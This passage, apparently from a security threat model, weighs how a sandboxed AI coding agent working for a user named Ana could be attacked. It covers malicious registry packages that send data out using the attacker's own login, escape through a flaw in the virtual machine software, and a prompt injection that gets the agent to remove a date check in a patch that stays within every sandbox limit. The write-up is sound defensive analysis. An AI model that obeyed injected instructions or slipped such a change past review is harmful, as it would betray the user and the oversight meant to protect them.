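Installing packages is the weakest stage. Package registries accept uploads, so hostile code could carry the attacker's own login, as the file in the Cowork attack did, and use it to send data out. Here the attacker would gain only a copy of a public library. If the code were private, Ana would have to prepare the packages elsewhere and block access to the registry throughout. An attacker could also escape through a flaw in the virtual machine software, though exploiting one takes much more skill than writing a persuasive README.

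The patch is still the most likely way for an attack to harm Ana. If an injection gets the agent to remove a date check, the change leaves the machine in the patch, the route Ana set up for legitimate work. The limits on files, network and credentials won't stop it because it doesn't violate any of them. Only a careful review or a test that the agent couldn't edit will catch it.
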